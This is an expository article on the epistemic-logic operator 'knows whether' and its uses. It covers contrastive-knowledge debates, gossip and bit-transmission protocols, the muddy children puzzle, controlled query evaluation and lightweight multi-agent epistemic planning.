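| Both, and Bob knows this | true | false | true | true |

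Only the last column fits the intuitive judgments. If Mary is German and Bob knows it, he can correctly answer "neither", so it would be strange to say that he doesn't know whether she is French or Italian. If he instead thinks she is French, he doesn't know. If she is both French and Italian but he knows of only one nationality, his answer is incomplete.

In ordinary conversation, "French or Italian?" suggests that exactly one of the two is correct. Aloni and colleagues treat this as an assumption speakers usually take for granted, not as part of the meaning. If it were part of the meaning, "Bob knows whether Mary is Italian, French or both" would be contradictory, and it isn't.

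### The television example again

Let b, j and f stand for Bush, Jackson and Ferrell being on television. The viewer considers two worlds possible, one with Bush on screen and one with Ferrell. Since j is false in both, Kw j is true. But b is true in only one of them, so Kw b is false. The formula for "She knows whether Bush or Jackson is on television", Kw b ∧ Kw j, is therefore false, and so is premise 3. She knows only that it isn't Jackson. Aloni and colleagues point out that this gives us no more reason to say she knows whether it is Bush or Jackson than to say she knows whether it is Ferrell or Jackson.

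They acknowledge that some competent speakers judge the sentence true, while others find it neither true nor false, just odd. To explain the oddness, they propose that "knows whether A or B" presupposes that the person knows whether A if and only if she knows whether B. The viewer knows whether Jackson is on television but not whether Bush is, so the presupposition fails. This would also explain why "She doesn't know whether Bush or Jackson is on television" sounds wrong, since it suggests that she is equally unsure about both.

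Symmetry may also account for one of Schaffer's supporting examples. A man left his keys on the table but remembers only that they aren't in the fridge. He can say "I forgot whether I left them on the table or by the phone", but not "I forgot whether I left them on the table or in the fridge". The second sentence suggests that he is unsure whether the keys are in the fridge, when he remembers that they aren't.

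To explain why some people judge premise 3 true, Aloni and colleagues extend the possible-worlds model to represent which possibilities a person is thinking about and which she ought to take into account. On their account, she knows that φ if she has φ in mind and φ is true in every world that she can't tell from the actual one and that she either considers or ought to consider.

Suppose the viewer is watching a live broadcast from the White House and Ferrell hasn't crossed her mind. An impersonator would be so far-fetched that she may ignore the possibility. Then only the world with Bush on screen counts, so she knows that Bush is on television and knows whether it is Bush or Jackson. She doesn't know whether it is Bush or Ferrell, but only because she isn't thinking about Ferrell.

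If she does think of Ferrell, she no longer knows that Bush is on television, and so no longer knows whether it is Bush or Jackson. The same is true if she ought to think of him, perhaps because the man on screen is making fun of his own policies. Premise 3 therefore holds only when she neither thinks of Ferrell nor ought to. This explanation relies on a condition that applies to all knowledge, so it gives no special reason to separate "whether" from "that".

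The account also raises a problem for Steglich-Petersen. Suppose you know that Mary is either French or Italian, and that Bob wrongly thinks she is either German or both French and Italian. Aloni and colleagues think you can properly say "Bob doesn't know whether Mary is French or Italian". If so, the sentence cannot presuppose that Bob knows she has exactly one of the two nationalities. They admit intuitions here are subtle. The producer examples do not depend on this presupposition, because they state directly what the viewer knows.

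### Do the two questions have the same answer?

Other replies reject premise 2, that "Bush is on television" answers both questions. Aloni and Égré (2010), in *Alternative questions and knowledge attributions*, analyse alternative questions in a way that avoids the problem. Kallestrup (2009), in *Knowledge-wh and the problem of convergent knowledge*, argues that a question can have more than one true answer. A defender of the reductive view can then say that the two questions have different answers, "Bush and not Jackson" and "Bush and not Ferrell".

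Schaffer replied in 2009 that one of these answers is still too easy to infer from the other. If the viewer knows that it is Bush and not Jackson, she can infer that it is Bush. Since Bush isn't Ferrell, she can then infer that it is Bush and not Ferrell, which makes the hard question easy again. But the reply works only if she knows that it is Bush and not Jackson. On the analysis of Aloni and colleagues, she knows this only if she can properly ignore Ferrell.

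Tweedt tries to block the inference by making the answer conditional. On his account, the viewer knows that if it is Bush or Jackson, it is Bush. She can know this just by ruling out Jackson, and it doesn't help her rule out Ferrell. Baumann (2018), in *Nearly Solving the Problem of Nearly Convergent Knowledge*, objects that in normal cases she would also know that it is Bush or Jackson. From that and the conditional, she could infer that it is Bush, and therefore not Ferrell.

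Baumann's extra assumption fits the viewer who heard from the producer that it would be Bush or Jackson, and she can rule out Ferrell. It doesn't fit Schaffer's original viewer, but Tweedt's proposal gives her very little knowledge. Since nobody is both Bush and Jackson, "If it is Bush or Jackson, it is Bush" is logically equivalent to "It isn't Jackson", provided "if" has its usual meaning in logic. She would know that even if she were watching Ferrell. Baumann thinks the problem remains unsolved for the two-place view of knowledge, but still prefers that view to Schaffer's.

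### Back to yes-or-no questions

This dispute gives little reason to reject the disjunctive definition of Kw, because the definition concerns only yes-or-no questions. Schaffer accepts that if p is true, then in any fixed context "She knows that p" is true exactly when "She knows whether p" is. This matches the equivalence K p = p ∧ Kw p. He also thinks that context can change the alternatives even for a yes-or-no question. Someone may know whether he has hands when the alternative is that he has stumps, but not when the alternative is that he is a brain in a vat hallucinating hands. But the change affects "knows that he has hands" in the same way, so each operator can still be defined in terms of the other as long as both use the same alternatives.

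Knowing whether and knowing that also coincide in Habgood-Coote's example of a scout group searching a path for litter. Each scout searches one section and finds nothing. Before the scouts share their results, the group arguably knows both whether the whole path is free of litter and that it is, while no single scout knows either.

The reductive view is harder to defend for open-ended questions. Phillips and George (2016) discuss Sue, who correctly believes that a shop called Newstopia sells Italian newspapers. In one version of the story, she also wrongly believes that PaperWorld sells them. George holds that Sue knows where to buy an Italian newspaper only in the version without the false belief, although she knows the same true answer in both. Phillips and George admit that the judgment is fragile. *Knowledge-wh and False Belief Sensitivity* (2023) discusses such cases in epistemic logic,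 along with the suggestion that a kind of luck may be compatible with knowing where or who but not with knowing that. Sue's problem cannot arise for a single yes-or-no question, because someone with consistent beliefs cannot believe both the true answer and the false one.

Questions that list alternatives, such as "whether A or B", are harder than plain yes-or-no questions because speakers disagree about which possibilities the viewer may ignore and what she already knows. But if Aloni and colleagues are right, these questions don't need a new operator, because knowing whether A or B is knowing whether A and knowing whether B.

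## Which communication protocols can be specified with "knows whether" alone?

A communication protocol is a set of rules for what each agent sends and when. Designers usually write the rules before anybody knows what the messages will contain. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses describe communication in a distributed system, such as a network of computers, as changing the system's state of knowledge. A protocol's goal can then be stated in terms of who should know what at the end. "Knows whether" is often enough to state the goal, but the instructions for reaching it can be harder to write without "knows that".

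### Gossip

In the gossip problem, each member of a group holds one secret, and the members can talk only by phone, two at a time. In every call, the two callers exchange all the secrets they have. The aim is for everybody to have every secret in as few calls as possible. Mathematicians have studied the problem since the early 1970s, and it is now also a test case for automated planning.

Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan have each voted yes or no on a proposal, and each vote is a secret. *Everyone knows that everyone knows* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and Ramezanian, 2020) traces a sequence of four calls. The table uses initials to list whose secrets each person has after each call.

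| Call | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any call | a | b | c | d |
| Ann and Bob | a, b | a, b | c | d |
| Carol and Dan | a, b | a, b | c, d | c, d |
| Ann and Carol | a, b, c, d | a, b | a, b, c, d | c, d |
| Bob and Dan | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |

Four votes can combine in 16 ways, so a model of the votes has 16 possible worlds. At the start, Ann knows only her own vote and considers eight worlds possible. After talking to Bob she considers four possible, and after talking to Carol only one. By the end of the fourth call, the other three have also narrowed the possibilities to one.

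The table would look the same for any combination of votes. A call merges two lists of names, and Bob's name goes onto Ann's list whether he voted yes or no. The same schedule of calls therefore works in all 16 worlds.

Let p_a mean that Ann voted yes, and similarly for the others. The goal is that Kw_i p_j should be true for every person i and every vote p_j, and after the fourth call it is true in every world. If only Ann and Carol voted yes, Ann's knowledge at the end is

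K_a p_a ∧ K_a ¬p_b ∧ K_a p_c ∧ K_a ¬p_d

This formula is false in the other 15 worlds. Fan and colleagues use gossip as one of their main examples because the value of a secret is irrelevant to the design of the protocol.

A designer who had only K could still state the goal by writing each Kw_i p_j as K_i p_j ∨ K_i ¬p_j. Herzig and Maffre, in *How to share knowledge by gossiping*, instead assume that every secret is true. K_i p_j then means that i knows j's secret, because K_i p_j and Kw_i p_j are equivalent wherever p_j is true. This assumption is harmless because the calls work the same way whatever the values of the secrets.

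The minimum number of calls for n people is 2n − 4 when n is at least four. *Dynamic Gossip* (2015) explains why this many calls are enough. Four people need four calls, and each additional person needs two more. A newcomer can phone one of the four before they start, to share her secret, and again after they finish, to learn the others. Six people need eight calls, while a call between every pair would take 15.

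The minimum can change if some people don't have each other's numbers. Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *Simple epistemic planning*, report that 2n − 4 calls are still enough in any connected network that contains a ring of four people, each of whom can call the next. Without such a ring, the minimum is 2n − 3.

### Knowing that everyone has every secret

In this literature, an expert is someone who has every secret. After the four calls, everybody is an expert, but nobody knows that everybody is. Ann knows that she and Carol are experts, because they became experts in the same call, but she doesn't know whether Bob and Dan have talked since.

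Van Ditmarsch and colleagues add four more calls, between Ann and Bob, Ann and Dan, Bob and Carol, and Carol and Dan. Nobody learns a new secret from these calls, but each caller learns that the other is an expert. After the eighth call, everyone knows that everyone is an expert.

Van Ditmarsch and Gattinger (2024), in *You can only be lucky once*, prove that eight calls is the minimum for four people to all know that everyone is an expert. For n people, the minimum is n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2, if callers exchange only secrets and notice only their own calls. Under these conditions, no number of calls can make everyone know that everyone knows that everyone is an expert.

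Getting just one person to know that everyone is an expert is quicker, taking 2n − 3 calls. Suppose the calls are, in order, between Ann and Bob, Carol and Dan, Bob and Dan, Ann and Dan, and Ann and Carol. When Ann talks to Dan, she finds that he is already an expert, so either Bob or Carol must have become one in a call with him. When she then talks to Carol, she finds that Carol had only two secrets, so it must have been Bob. Ann now knows that all four are experts, although she hasn't talked to Bob since the first call. Her reasoning depends on who had which secrets, and would be the same for any combination of votes.

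At level 1 everyone has every secret, at level 2 everyone knows that everyone has every secret, and so on. Reaching the higher levels takes fewer calls if callers can also tell each other who knows what. Cooper and colleagues, like Herzig and Maffre, prove that level k then takes (k + 1)(n − 2) calls, so ten people reach level 2 in 24 calls instead of 53. Herzig and Maffre point out that if everybody also knows the schedule and can see a clock, the original 2n − 4 calls are enough for common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows all the secrets, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

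At these higher levels, replacing "knows that" with "knows whether" changes the goal. Let E stand for "everyone is an expert", which is a conjunction of Kw formulas. The level 2 goal is K_i E for every person i, which a language with only Kw can express as E ∧ Kw_i E. The conjunct E is needed because Kw_i E alone is already true for every person before the first call. Ann, for example, has only her own secret, so she knows that E is false, and therefore knows whether E is true.

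Actions that depend on the secrets can also require "knows that". Cooper and colleagues imagine several firms negotiating a joint contract, where each firm's secret is its agreement to the terms. A firm may refuse to spend any money until it knows that all the others know that everybody agrees. If one firm might reject the terms, the firms can all use a gossip protocol to learn whether everybody agrees, but they should start spending only if everybody does.

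### The agent and the designer

An agent in a protocol usually ends up knowing a particular truth, for example that Bob voted no, but the designer has to describe what the agent will know before anyone can say which truth it will be.

Computer scientists make this precise with the notion of a run, which *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) defines as a complete description of what happens over time in one possible execution. A system is a set of runs. With a fixed schedule of four calls, the gossip system has 16 runs, one for each combination of votes. The designer wants a goal that is met in every run. "Ann knows whether Bob voted no" is true at the end of all 16, while "Ann knows that Bob voted no" is true at the end of only eight.

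Agents sometimes need "knows whether" too. Early work on gossip assumed that a central scheduler decided the order of the calls. *Epistemic Protocols for Distributed Gossiping* (Apt, 2016) studies protocols in which the agents instead follow individual rules that refer to their own knowledge. One well-known rule, included in *Dynamic Gossip*, lets a person call anyone whose number she has but whose secret she doesn't know. Ann can apply this rule to Bob by checking that ¬Kw_a p_b is true. Checking "Ann doesn't know that Bob voted yes" instead would let her keep calling Bob after learning that he voted no.

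The values of the secrets start to matter when a call can go wrong. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) allows at most one transmission error, which turns one yes into a no or the reverse. Suppose Bob voted yes and Ann hears "yes" in their first call. She still doesn't know how he voted, because an error might have turned a no into a yes. If she hears "yes" again in a second call, she knows that he voted yes, because there can't have been two errors. If she hears "no", she needs a third call to settle it by majority.

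The designer can therefore no longer treat a call as merging two lists of names, because the agents have to compare the values they receive. But the comparison treats yes and no alike, and the goal is still for everyone to know whether each person voted yes. Cignarale and colleagues use a separate symbol for knowing the value of a secret. They define it as a disjunction and compare it to Kw.

An error can also leave everyone with an opinion about every secret, but with some of those opinions wrong. In one of their examples, Ann receives the wrong value for Bob's secret and passes it on to Carol, who passes it on to Dan. Ann later corrects her mistake by calling Bob twice. At that point everyone has exactly one value for each secret, but Carol and Dan are still wrong about Bob's. If everybody can keep calling everybody else, more calls will eventually correct this.

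### Sending one bit over an unreliable line

In the bit-transmission problem, a sender S has to send a receiver R the value of one bit. The line between them can lose messages in either direction but doesn't change them. In the simplest solution, S sends the bit in every round until it gets an acknowledgement from R, and R sends an acknowledgement in every round after it receives the bit.

Computer scientists often describe such behaviour with a knowledge-based program, whose instructions depend on what an agent knows. Let p mean that the bit is 1. Halpern and Moses give a program for the sender, and Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, give programs for both sides. With Kw, these become:

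- Sender: if K_S Kw_R p, do nothing. Otherwise, send the bit.
- Receiver: if Kw_R p and not K_R K_S Kw_R p, send an acknowledgement.

The sender thus repeats the bit until it knows that the receiver knows the bit's value. Neither paper has Kw in its formal language. Both write out "R knows that the bit is 0 or R knows that the bit is 1" and immediately abbreviate it.

Knapp and colleagues use a model with eight states, which differ in the value of the bit, whether the bit has arrived, and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The program never reaches the two states in which an acknowledgement has arrived but the bit hasn't, because R acknowledges the bit only after learning its value. This leaves three states for each value of the bit.

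Suppose the bit is 1. At first R considers both values possible. When the bit arrives, Kw_R p becomes true, but S cannot see this and keeps sending. When S receives an acknowledgement, it can rule out every state in which R doesn't know the bit, so K_S Kw_R p becomes true and S stops.

The acknowledgement need not include the bit's value, because S already has it. From p and Kw_R p, S can infer K_R p. If the bit had been 0, S could have inferred K_R ¬p from the same acknowledgement. Someone who overheard only the acknowledgement would learn that R knows the bit's value, but would not learn the value itself.

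The same idea works for a long sequence of bits. In *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (2009), the receiver asks for the earliest bit it doesn't know. The sender learns from a request for bit 20 that the receiver knows all the earlier bits, so the receiver doesn't have to send any of them back.

The receiver in the one-bit program never stops sending acknowledgements, because it can't detect whether any have arrived. In the handbook chapter by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann and Bob have a similar problem when Ann e-mails Bob about a dinner. Ann doesn't know that Bob has read the message until he replies, and then Bob doesn't know that she has read his reply, so the chapter recommends that they use the phone.

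As with gossip, the outer operator in the sender's program has to be "that", because the sender should stop only when it knows that the receiver knows the bit. If S knows that R starts out ignorant and that no message has yet gone out, then S knows that R doesn't know the bit, which makes Kw_S Kw_R p true. A sender told to do nothing if Kw_S Kw_R p would therefore never send anything. "Whether" is right for the receiver's knowledge, since the receiver needs to learn the bit whatever its value.

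### Stopping earlier

A knowledge-based program has the advantage of not specifying how the sender S finds things out. If every message arrives in the same round, S can stop after one round without waiting for an acknowledgement. If S knows from the start that R knows the bit, S doesn't need to send anything.

Halpern and Moses also consider a line on which every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. A sender that waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times, and one that stops when it knows that the bit has arrived sends it five times. Sending it once would be enough, since delivery is certain, so it seems better to tell S to stop as soon as it knows that R will eventually receive the bit.

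No sender can follow this instruction. If S is about to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it shouldn't send it. If S is never going to send the bit, it knows that the bit won't arrive, so it should send it. Halpern and Moses report that this program appeared in a draft of a textbook on reasoning about knowledge, and that the textbook's authors took several months to notice the problem.

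Halpern and Moses have S ask whether R would eventually learn the bit even if S sent nothing more. To answer this, S must consider what would happen if it departed from its own protocol. They therefore replace knowledge with a kind of belief that lets S believe everyone is following the protocol without treating departures from it as impossible.

This affects how they define "whether". If B_R means "R believes that", B_R p ∨ B_R ¬p could be true even if R had the wrong value. Halpern and Moses therefore use

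(p ∧ B_R p) ∨ (¬p ∧ B_R ¬p)

which means that R has a correct belief about the bit. With K in place of B, the extra p and ¬p would change nothing, because knowledge is factive.

Other programs need "that" even when they refer only to an agent's knowledge of plain facts. Halpern and Moses start with a simple program in which the agent adds 1 to y if it knows that x = 0. With "whether" in place of "that", the agent would also add 1 to y when it knew that x was not 0.

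Consensus protocols, in which several agents have to settle on a single value even if some of them are faulty, have the same feature. The program in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) tests for a shared belief that some agent started with a value v. An agent has a reason to choose v only if somebody started with it, so knowing whether somebody did isn't enough. A designer can still write one rule for every v, but it has to use "that".

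### The muddy children

Three children, Ann, Bob and Carol, can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Ann and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol does not. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks if any of them knows whether their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, and they all answer truthfully at the same time.

Each of the three children may be muddy or clean, so there are initially eight possible worlds. The father's announcement removes the world in which all three are clean, leaving seven.

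When he first asks his question, nobody can answer. Their silence works like a public announcement that no child knows whether they are muddy. That announcement would be false if exactly one child were muddy, since that child would see two clean foreheads and work out the answer. The silence therefore removes three worlds and leaves four, three in which exactly two children are muddy and one in which all three are.

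Ann can see that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean. If Ann were clean, Bob would be the only muddy child, and he would not have stayed silent. Ann therefore knows that she is muddy, and Bob knows that he is muddy by the same reasoning. When their father asks again, they both say that they know, so announcing that nobody knows has made that claim false.

Fan and colleagues use this puzzle to show how concisely a language with Kw and public announcements can describe such conversations. Let m_a mean that Ann is muddy, and similarly for the others. The silence then amounts to

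¬Kw_a m_a ∧ ¬Kw_b m_b ∧ ¬Kw_c m_c

But "nobody knows that they are muddy", which is just as short, would work equally well here:

¬K_a m_a ∧ ¬K_b m_b ∧ ¬K_c m_c

These formulas could differ only in a world where some child knew that they were clean. A child can know this only if they can rule out the world where they are muddy and everything else is the same. But until somebody answers, the announcements remove only worlds with too few muddy children, so if a world remains, the same world with one more muddy child also remains. No child therefore knows that they are clean in any of the seven worlds or in any of the four, and both formulas remove the same worlds.

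The formulas differ in truth value once Ann and Bob have answered. Ann and Bob would both know the answer only if they were the only muddy children, so just one world remains and Carol now knows that she is clean. All three children know whether they are muddy, but it is false that all three know that they are muddy.

In the usual version of the puzzle, "whether" is convenient but not essential. It would matter from the start if the father had announced that at least one child was clean. This would remove the world in which all three are muddy. In the seven remaining worlds, no child could know that they were muddy, so announcing that nobody knows that they are muddy would remove nothing. Announcing that nobody knows whether they are muddy would remove the three worlds with exactly one clean child. To use the same question after either opening announcement, the father would therefore need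 "whether".

### Keeping a test result secret

A protocol can also be designed to keep somebody ignorant. Controlled query evaluation, for example, protects confidential information in a database that users can query. As *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert 2005) describes, an administrator lists the information to hide, and a program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it. The censor has to account for what the user could infer by combining the new answer with earlier ones and with background knowledge.

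Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* compares policies based on "secrecies" with policies based on "potential secrets". Suppose a database contains the result of a patient's HIV test, and let ψ mean that the patient tested positive. If ψ is a secrecy, a user u must not learn whether ψ is true, so the policy is ¬Kw_u ψ. If ψ is a potential secret, the user must not learn that ψ is true but may learn that it is false, so the policy is ¬K_u ψ. In Biskup and Weibert's medical example of a potential secret, it must always seem possible to the user that a certain person does not have AIDS.

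Suppose that the user asks for the test result, and that the censor must either tell the truth or refuse to answer. If ψ is a potential secret, the censor has to refuse whether the result is positive or negative. A negative answer would not reveal the secret, but if the censor refused only when the result was positive, a user who knew how it worked could infer from a refusal that the patient was positive. If ψ is a secrecy, the censor also has to refuse in both cases, because either answer would reveal whether ψ is true.

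The designer of the censor has to consider both runs here. If the patient is negative, nobody can know that the patient is positive, so the user cannot violate ¬K_u ψ in that run. The censor still has to refuse, to protect patients who are positive.

For other queries, the two policies have different effects. Suppose that a blood bank accepts donors only after a negative HIV test, and the user asks whether it accepted this patient yesterday. "Yes" would reveal that the patient tested negative, but "no" would reveal nothing about the test, since most people don't give blood on any given day. If ψ is a potential secret, the censor can answer truthfully in either case. If ψ is a secrecy, the censor has to refuse when the answer is "yes". It then also has to withhold the harmless "no", because otherwise a refusal would reveal that the answer is "yes".

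Lying protects potential secrets better than secrecies. To protect a potential secret, the censor can say that every patient tested negative. A user who believes this forms an opinion that the policy allows, and a user who knows about the practice learns nothing. This would not protect a secrecy, because a trusting user would have the right answer about every patient who really was negative. The censor could instead always give the opposite of the true result. Trusting users would then always be wrong, so strictly speaking they would never know whether a patient was positive. But users who knew about the practice could reverse the answers.

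A censor that lies also has to keep its answers consistent. Suppose that a patient has HIV but not hepatitis B, and that both diagnoses are potential secrets. The user asks if the patient has at least one of the two, and the censor truthfully says yes, because this doesn't reveal which. The user then asks about HIV, and the censor lies and says no. When the user asks about hepatitis B, "no" would contradict the earlier answers, while "yes" would make the user believe one of the potential secrets. To avoid this, the censor should have lied when asked the first question.

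Biskup and Bonatti bring lying, refusal and combinations of the two into one framework that also accounts for whether users know what the policy protects. Research on these methods has found that if users don't know which secrecies are in force, refusal can protect the same secrecies as lying while giving more useful answers. If users know what the policy protects, combining lying and refusal is secure for both potential secrets and secrecies, and can give more useful answers than either method alone.

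The choice between the policies matters less to somebody hiding a truth they already know. *A logical perspective on intending to keep a true secret* (2024) concerns an agent who intends to keep another agent from knowing that φ. If φ is true, ¬K φ and ¬Kw φ are equivalent for the other agent. A hospital administrator has to choose because the rules must also cover patients whose results nobody has seen yet.

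### Sharing cards in front of an eavesdropper

Some protocols must inform certain agents while keeping others ignorant. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues discuss a puzzle with seven cards, in which Alice and Betty draw three each and Eve gets the last one. All three know which cards are in the pack. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards, but Eve can hear everything they say. At the end, she should still know only her own card.

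With Kw, a designer can state the goal for all 140 possible deals at once. For every card, Alice should know whether Betty holds it, and Betty should know whether Alice holds it. For every card except her own, Eve should not know whether Alice holds it.

Suppose that Alice has cards 0, 1 and 2, Betty has 3, 4 and 5, and Eve has 6. One solution is for Alice to announce that her hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246. Betty holds at least one card from each of the last four hands, so she knows that Alice has 012. Eve can rule out only the two hands that include card 6, leaving 012, 034 and 135. Each card from 0 to 5 appears in at least one of these hands but not all, so Eve doesn't know whether Alice has it. Betty then announces that Eve has card 6. Alice now knows Betty's cards, and Eve learns nothing new.

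Alice can't name Eve's card, even though doing so would let Betty work out Alice's hand, because the rules allow players to announce only what they know. Alice knows that one of the four cards she can't account for is Eve's, so she knows that one of four possible announcements is true, but she doesn't know which. Somebody who could see all the cards could tell her, but a protocol that Alice can follow has to work from her own three cards.

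## What does a planner gain by recording who knows whether what?

Computer scientists worked out the gossip schedules and the bit-transmission programs by hand. A planner is a program that automates this kind of work. Given a description of the initial situation, the available actions and a goal, it searches for actions that achieve the goal. In epistemic planning, the situation and the goal can include what agents know.

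### Branches and sensing

Suppose a traveller plans to cross a bridge if it is open and to take the ferry otherwise. She can carry out this plan only if, when she has to choose, she knows whether the bridge is open. In general, an agent i can carry out "if φ, do a; otherwise, do b" only if Kw_i φ is true when i reaches the branch. Robert Moore made this point in the 1980s, in a formal theory of knowledge and action. Requiring K_i φ instead would be too strong, because the agent could then never take the second branch.

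The traveller can find out by walking up to the bridge and looking, which planning researchers call a sensing action. In Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque's 1993 account, sensing p rules out every world in which p's truth value differs from the actual one, so Kw_i p is true afterwards whatever the agent found. A planner can therefore put "look at the bridge" before the branch without predicting what the traveller will see.

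To conclude that the agent will know that p, one also needs to know that p is true. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), an agent doesn't know whether an object is made of glass, and learns by testing it that it is. We can conclude that the agent will know the object is glass only because the example stipulates that it is. Without that stipulation, we could conclude only that the agent will know whether the object is glass.

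Wan, Fang and Liu (2021), in *A general multi-agent epistemic planner based on higher-order belief change*, describe a planner for several agents whose plans are trees that branch on the results of sensing. They note that many other epistemic planners produce only fixed sequences of actions. A fixed sequence is often enough when the agents only have to pass on information, as in gossip.

### Why literals are not enough

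When several agents are involved, a planner may also have to track what they know about each other's knowledge. The most general approach uses dynamic epistemic logic, which represents the situation as a possible-worlds model and each action as a similar model of possible events. It can therefore describe agents who are unsure what has just happened. But the models typically grow exponentially as actions accumulate, according to *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Epistemic Planning* (Herzig, 2020).

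A more basic problem is that planning in this logic is undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every initial situation, set of actions and goal, whether a plan exists. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, notes that decidability is still open when actions change no facts and their preconditions contain no nested knowledge operators.

Many researchers therefore restrict the language. One popular restriction allows only epistemic literals, which are chains of "knows that" and "not" in front of a single variable, such as K_a p or K_a ¬K_b p. A planner can treat each literal as an ordinary true-or-false variable and use the methods of classical planning, which does not represent knowledge. Muise, Belle and colleagues take this approach in *Efficient multi-agent epistemic planning*.

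Literals can't express "I don't know whether p, but I know that you know whether p". If Ann is the speaker and Bob the listener, this is

¬K_a p ∧ ¬K_a ¬p ∧ K_a(K_b p ∨ K_b ¬p)

The first two parts are literals, but the third has an "or" inside K_a. Replacing it with K_a K_b p ∨ K_a K_b ¬p would change the meaning, because Ann would then know the answer herself. This gap is serious because people usually ask someone they expect to know the answer. Herzig (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision in a Lightweight Logic*, describes such knowledge as a precondition of asking questions.

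### Atoms built from "knows whether"

Andreas Herzig, Martin Cooper, Elise Perrotin and their colleagues use Kw instead. Their basic sentences, or atoms, are chains of Kw in front of a variable, such as p, Kw_b p and Kw_a Kw_b p. They can combine atoms freely with "and", "or" and "not", but these words can't appear inside an atom. Ann's sentence becomes

¬Kw_a p ∧ Kw_b p ∧ Kw_a Kw_b p

The last two parts together mean that Ann knows that Bob knows whether p, because K φ is equivalent to φ ∧ Kw φ. Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2021) use this sentence in *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning* to show what their language gains over literals.

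The atoms also need fewer rules than literals. For one agent and one variable p, the literals p, K p and K ¬p have eight combinations of truth values, but only four are possible, because nobody can know a falsehood. A planner that treats these literals as separate variables needs extra rules to exclude the other four. The atoms p and Kw p have only four combinations, and all four are possible.

The same holds for longer chains, with one exception. In S5, agents always know whether they know something, so Kw_a Kw_a p is always true. The planner can leave out atoms that repeat an agent in this way, and the remaining atoms are logically independent.

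A situation is then a list of the true atoms, and every atom not on the list is false. The list also determines which worlds each agent considers possible. Ann can't tell the actual situation from another if they agree on every atom whose truth value she knows. Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, point out that the planner therefore never has to store the possible worlds.

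Statements with "knows that" can take more space in this language. "Ann knows that Bob knows that p" needs four atoms:

K_a K_b p = p ∧ Kw_a p ∧ Kw_b p ∧ Kw_a Kw_b p

Each agent added to the front of the chain doubles the number, so "Carol knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that p" needs eight.

### Reading a message while somebody watches

Perrotin (2019), in a talk also called *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning*, gives an example with two agents outside a room that contains a message. They can enter, leave, display the message, and ask each other about it. The goal is for both to be outside with common knowledge of the message.

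Call the agents Ann and Bob, and suppose the message answers a yes-or-no question. Let m mean that the answer is yes, and let in_b mean that Bob is in the room. At first m is the only true atom. One plan has four steps:

| Action | Atoms added | Atoms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob enters the room | in_b | none |
| Bob displays the message | Kw_b m, Kw_a Kw_b m | none |
| Bob leaves the room | none | in_b |
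| Ann asks Bob about the message | CKw m | none |

When Bob displays the message, he reads it while Ann watches from outside. She can see that he is reading it but not what it says. The two new atoms record this. Kw_a m is not on the list, so Ann still doesn't know whether m is true. Kw_b Kw_a Kw_b m is also missing, so Bob doesn't know whether Ann has noticed that he read the message.

The precondition for Ann's question is that she does not know whether m, Bob does, and she knows that he does. She meets it because she watched. If she had looked away, Kw_a Kw_b m would be false and the planner could not use this action.

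The atom CKw m means that Ann and Bob have either common knowledge that m is true or common knowledge that it is false. It implies infinitely many other atoms, such as Kw_a m, Kw_b m and Kw_a Kw_b m, but the planner needs to store only CKw m. When the planner translates the problem into classical planning, it replaces each condition with a list of atoms, any of which would satisfy it. For example, "Kw_a m" becomes "Kw_a m or CKw m".

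Perrotin's other solution takes five steps. Both agents enter, one of them displays the message, and both leave.

None of the actions has a precondition that mentions m itself. If the answer had been no, the initial list would have been empty and the same four steps would have worked, so the planner needs no branch. It would need one if Ann had to cross the bridge after a yes and take the ferry after a no.

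### Complexity and experiments

Cooper and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that deciding whether a formula of this language can be true in some situation is NP-complete, just as it is for ordinary propositional logic. For full epistemic logic with two or more agents, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder.

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as it is for classical planning. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Some of these problems may still take a very long time to solve, but each has an algorithm that solves it, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists in dynamic epistemic logic.

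The translation also lets researchers use existing software. For their experiments, Cooper and colleagues encoded problems in PDDL, the standard input language for planners, and gave them to a planner from the 2014 International Planning Competition. In one problem, a student wants to learn the topic of an exam that the teacher keeps in her office. The student has to end up outside the office without the teacher knowing that the student knows. If e stands for the topic, t for the teacher and s for the student, the goal is

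Kw_s e ∧ ¬Kw_t Kw_s e ∧ ¬in_s

If the teacher always closes the door when she leaves, the planner finds no plan. The student could slip in, stay behind and read the exam alone, but only the teacher can open the door again, and when she comes in she will see that the student knows the topic. If the teacher sometimes leaves the door open, the planner finds a four-step plan in which the teacher opens the door and the student goes in, reads the exam and goes out. The teacher can use the planner as a security check, since she wants to know whether any plan exists.

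The planner also solved versions of the gossip problem. For five people, it confirmed that nine calls are the minimum for everyone to know that everyone knows every secret, if callers can also pass on who knows what. The more novel experiments required somebody to stay ignorant. Five people can all learn every secret in six calls, and six calls are still enough if the first person must not learn the second person's secret.

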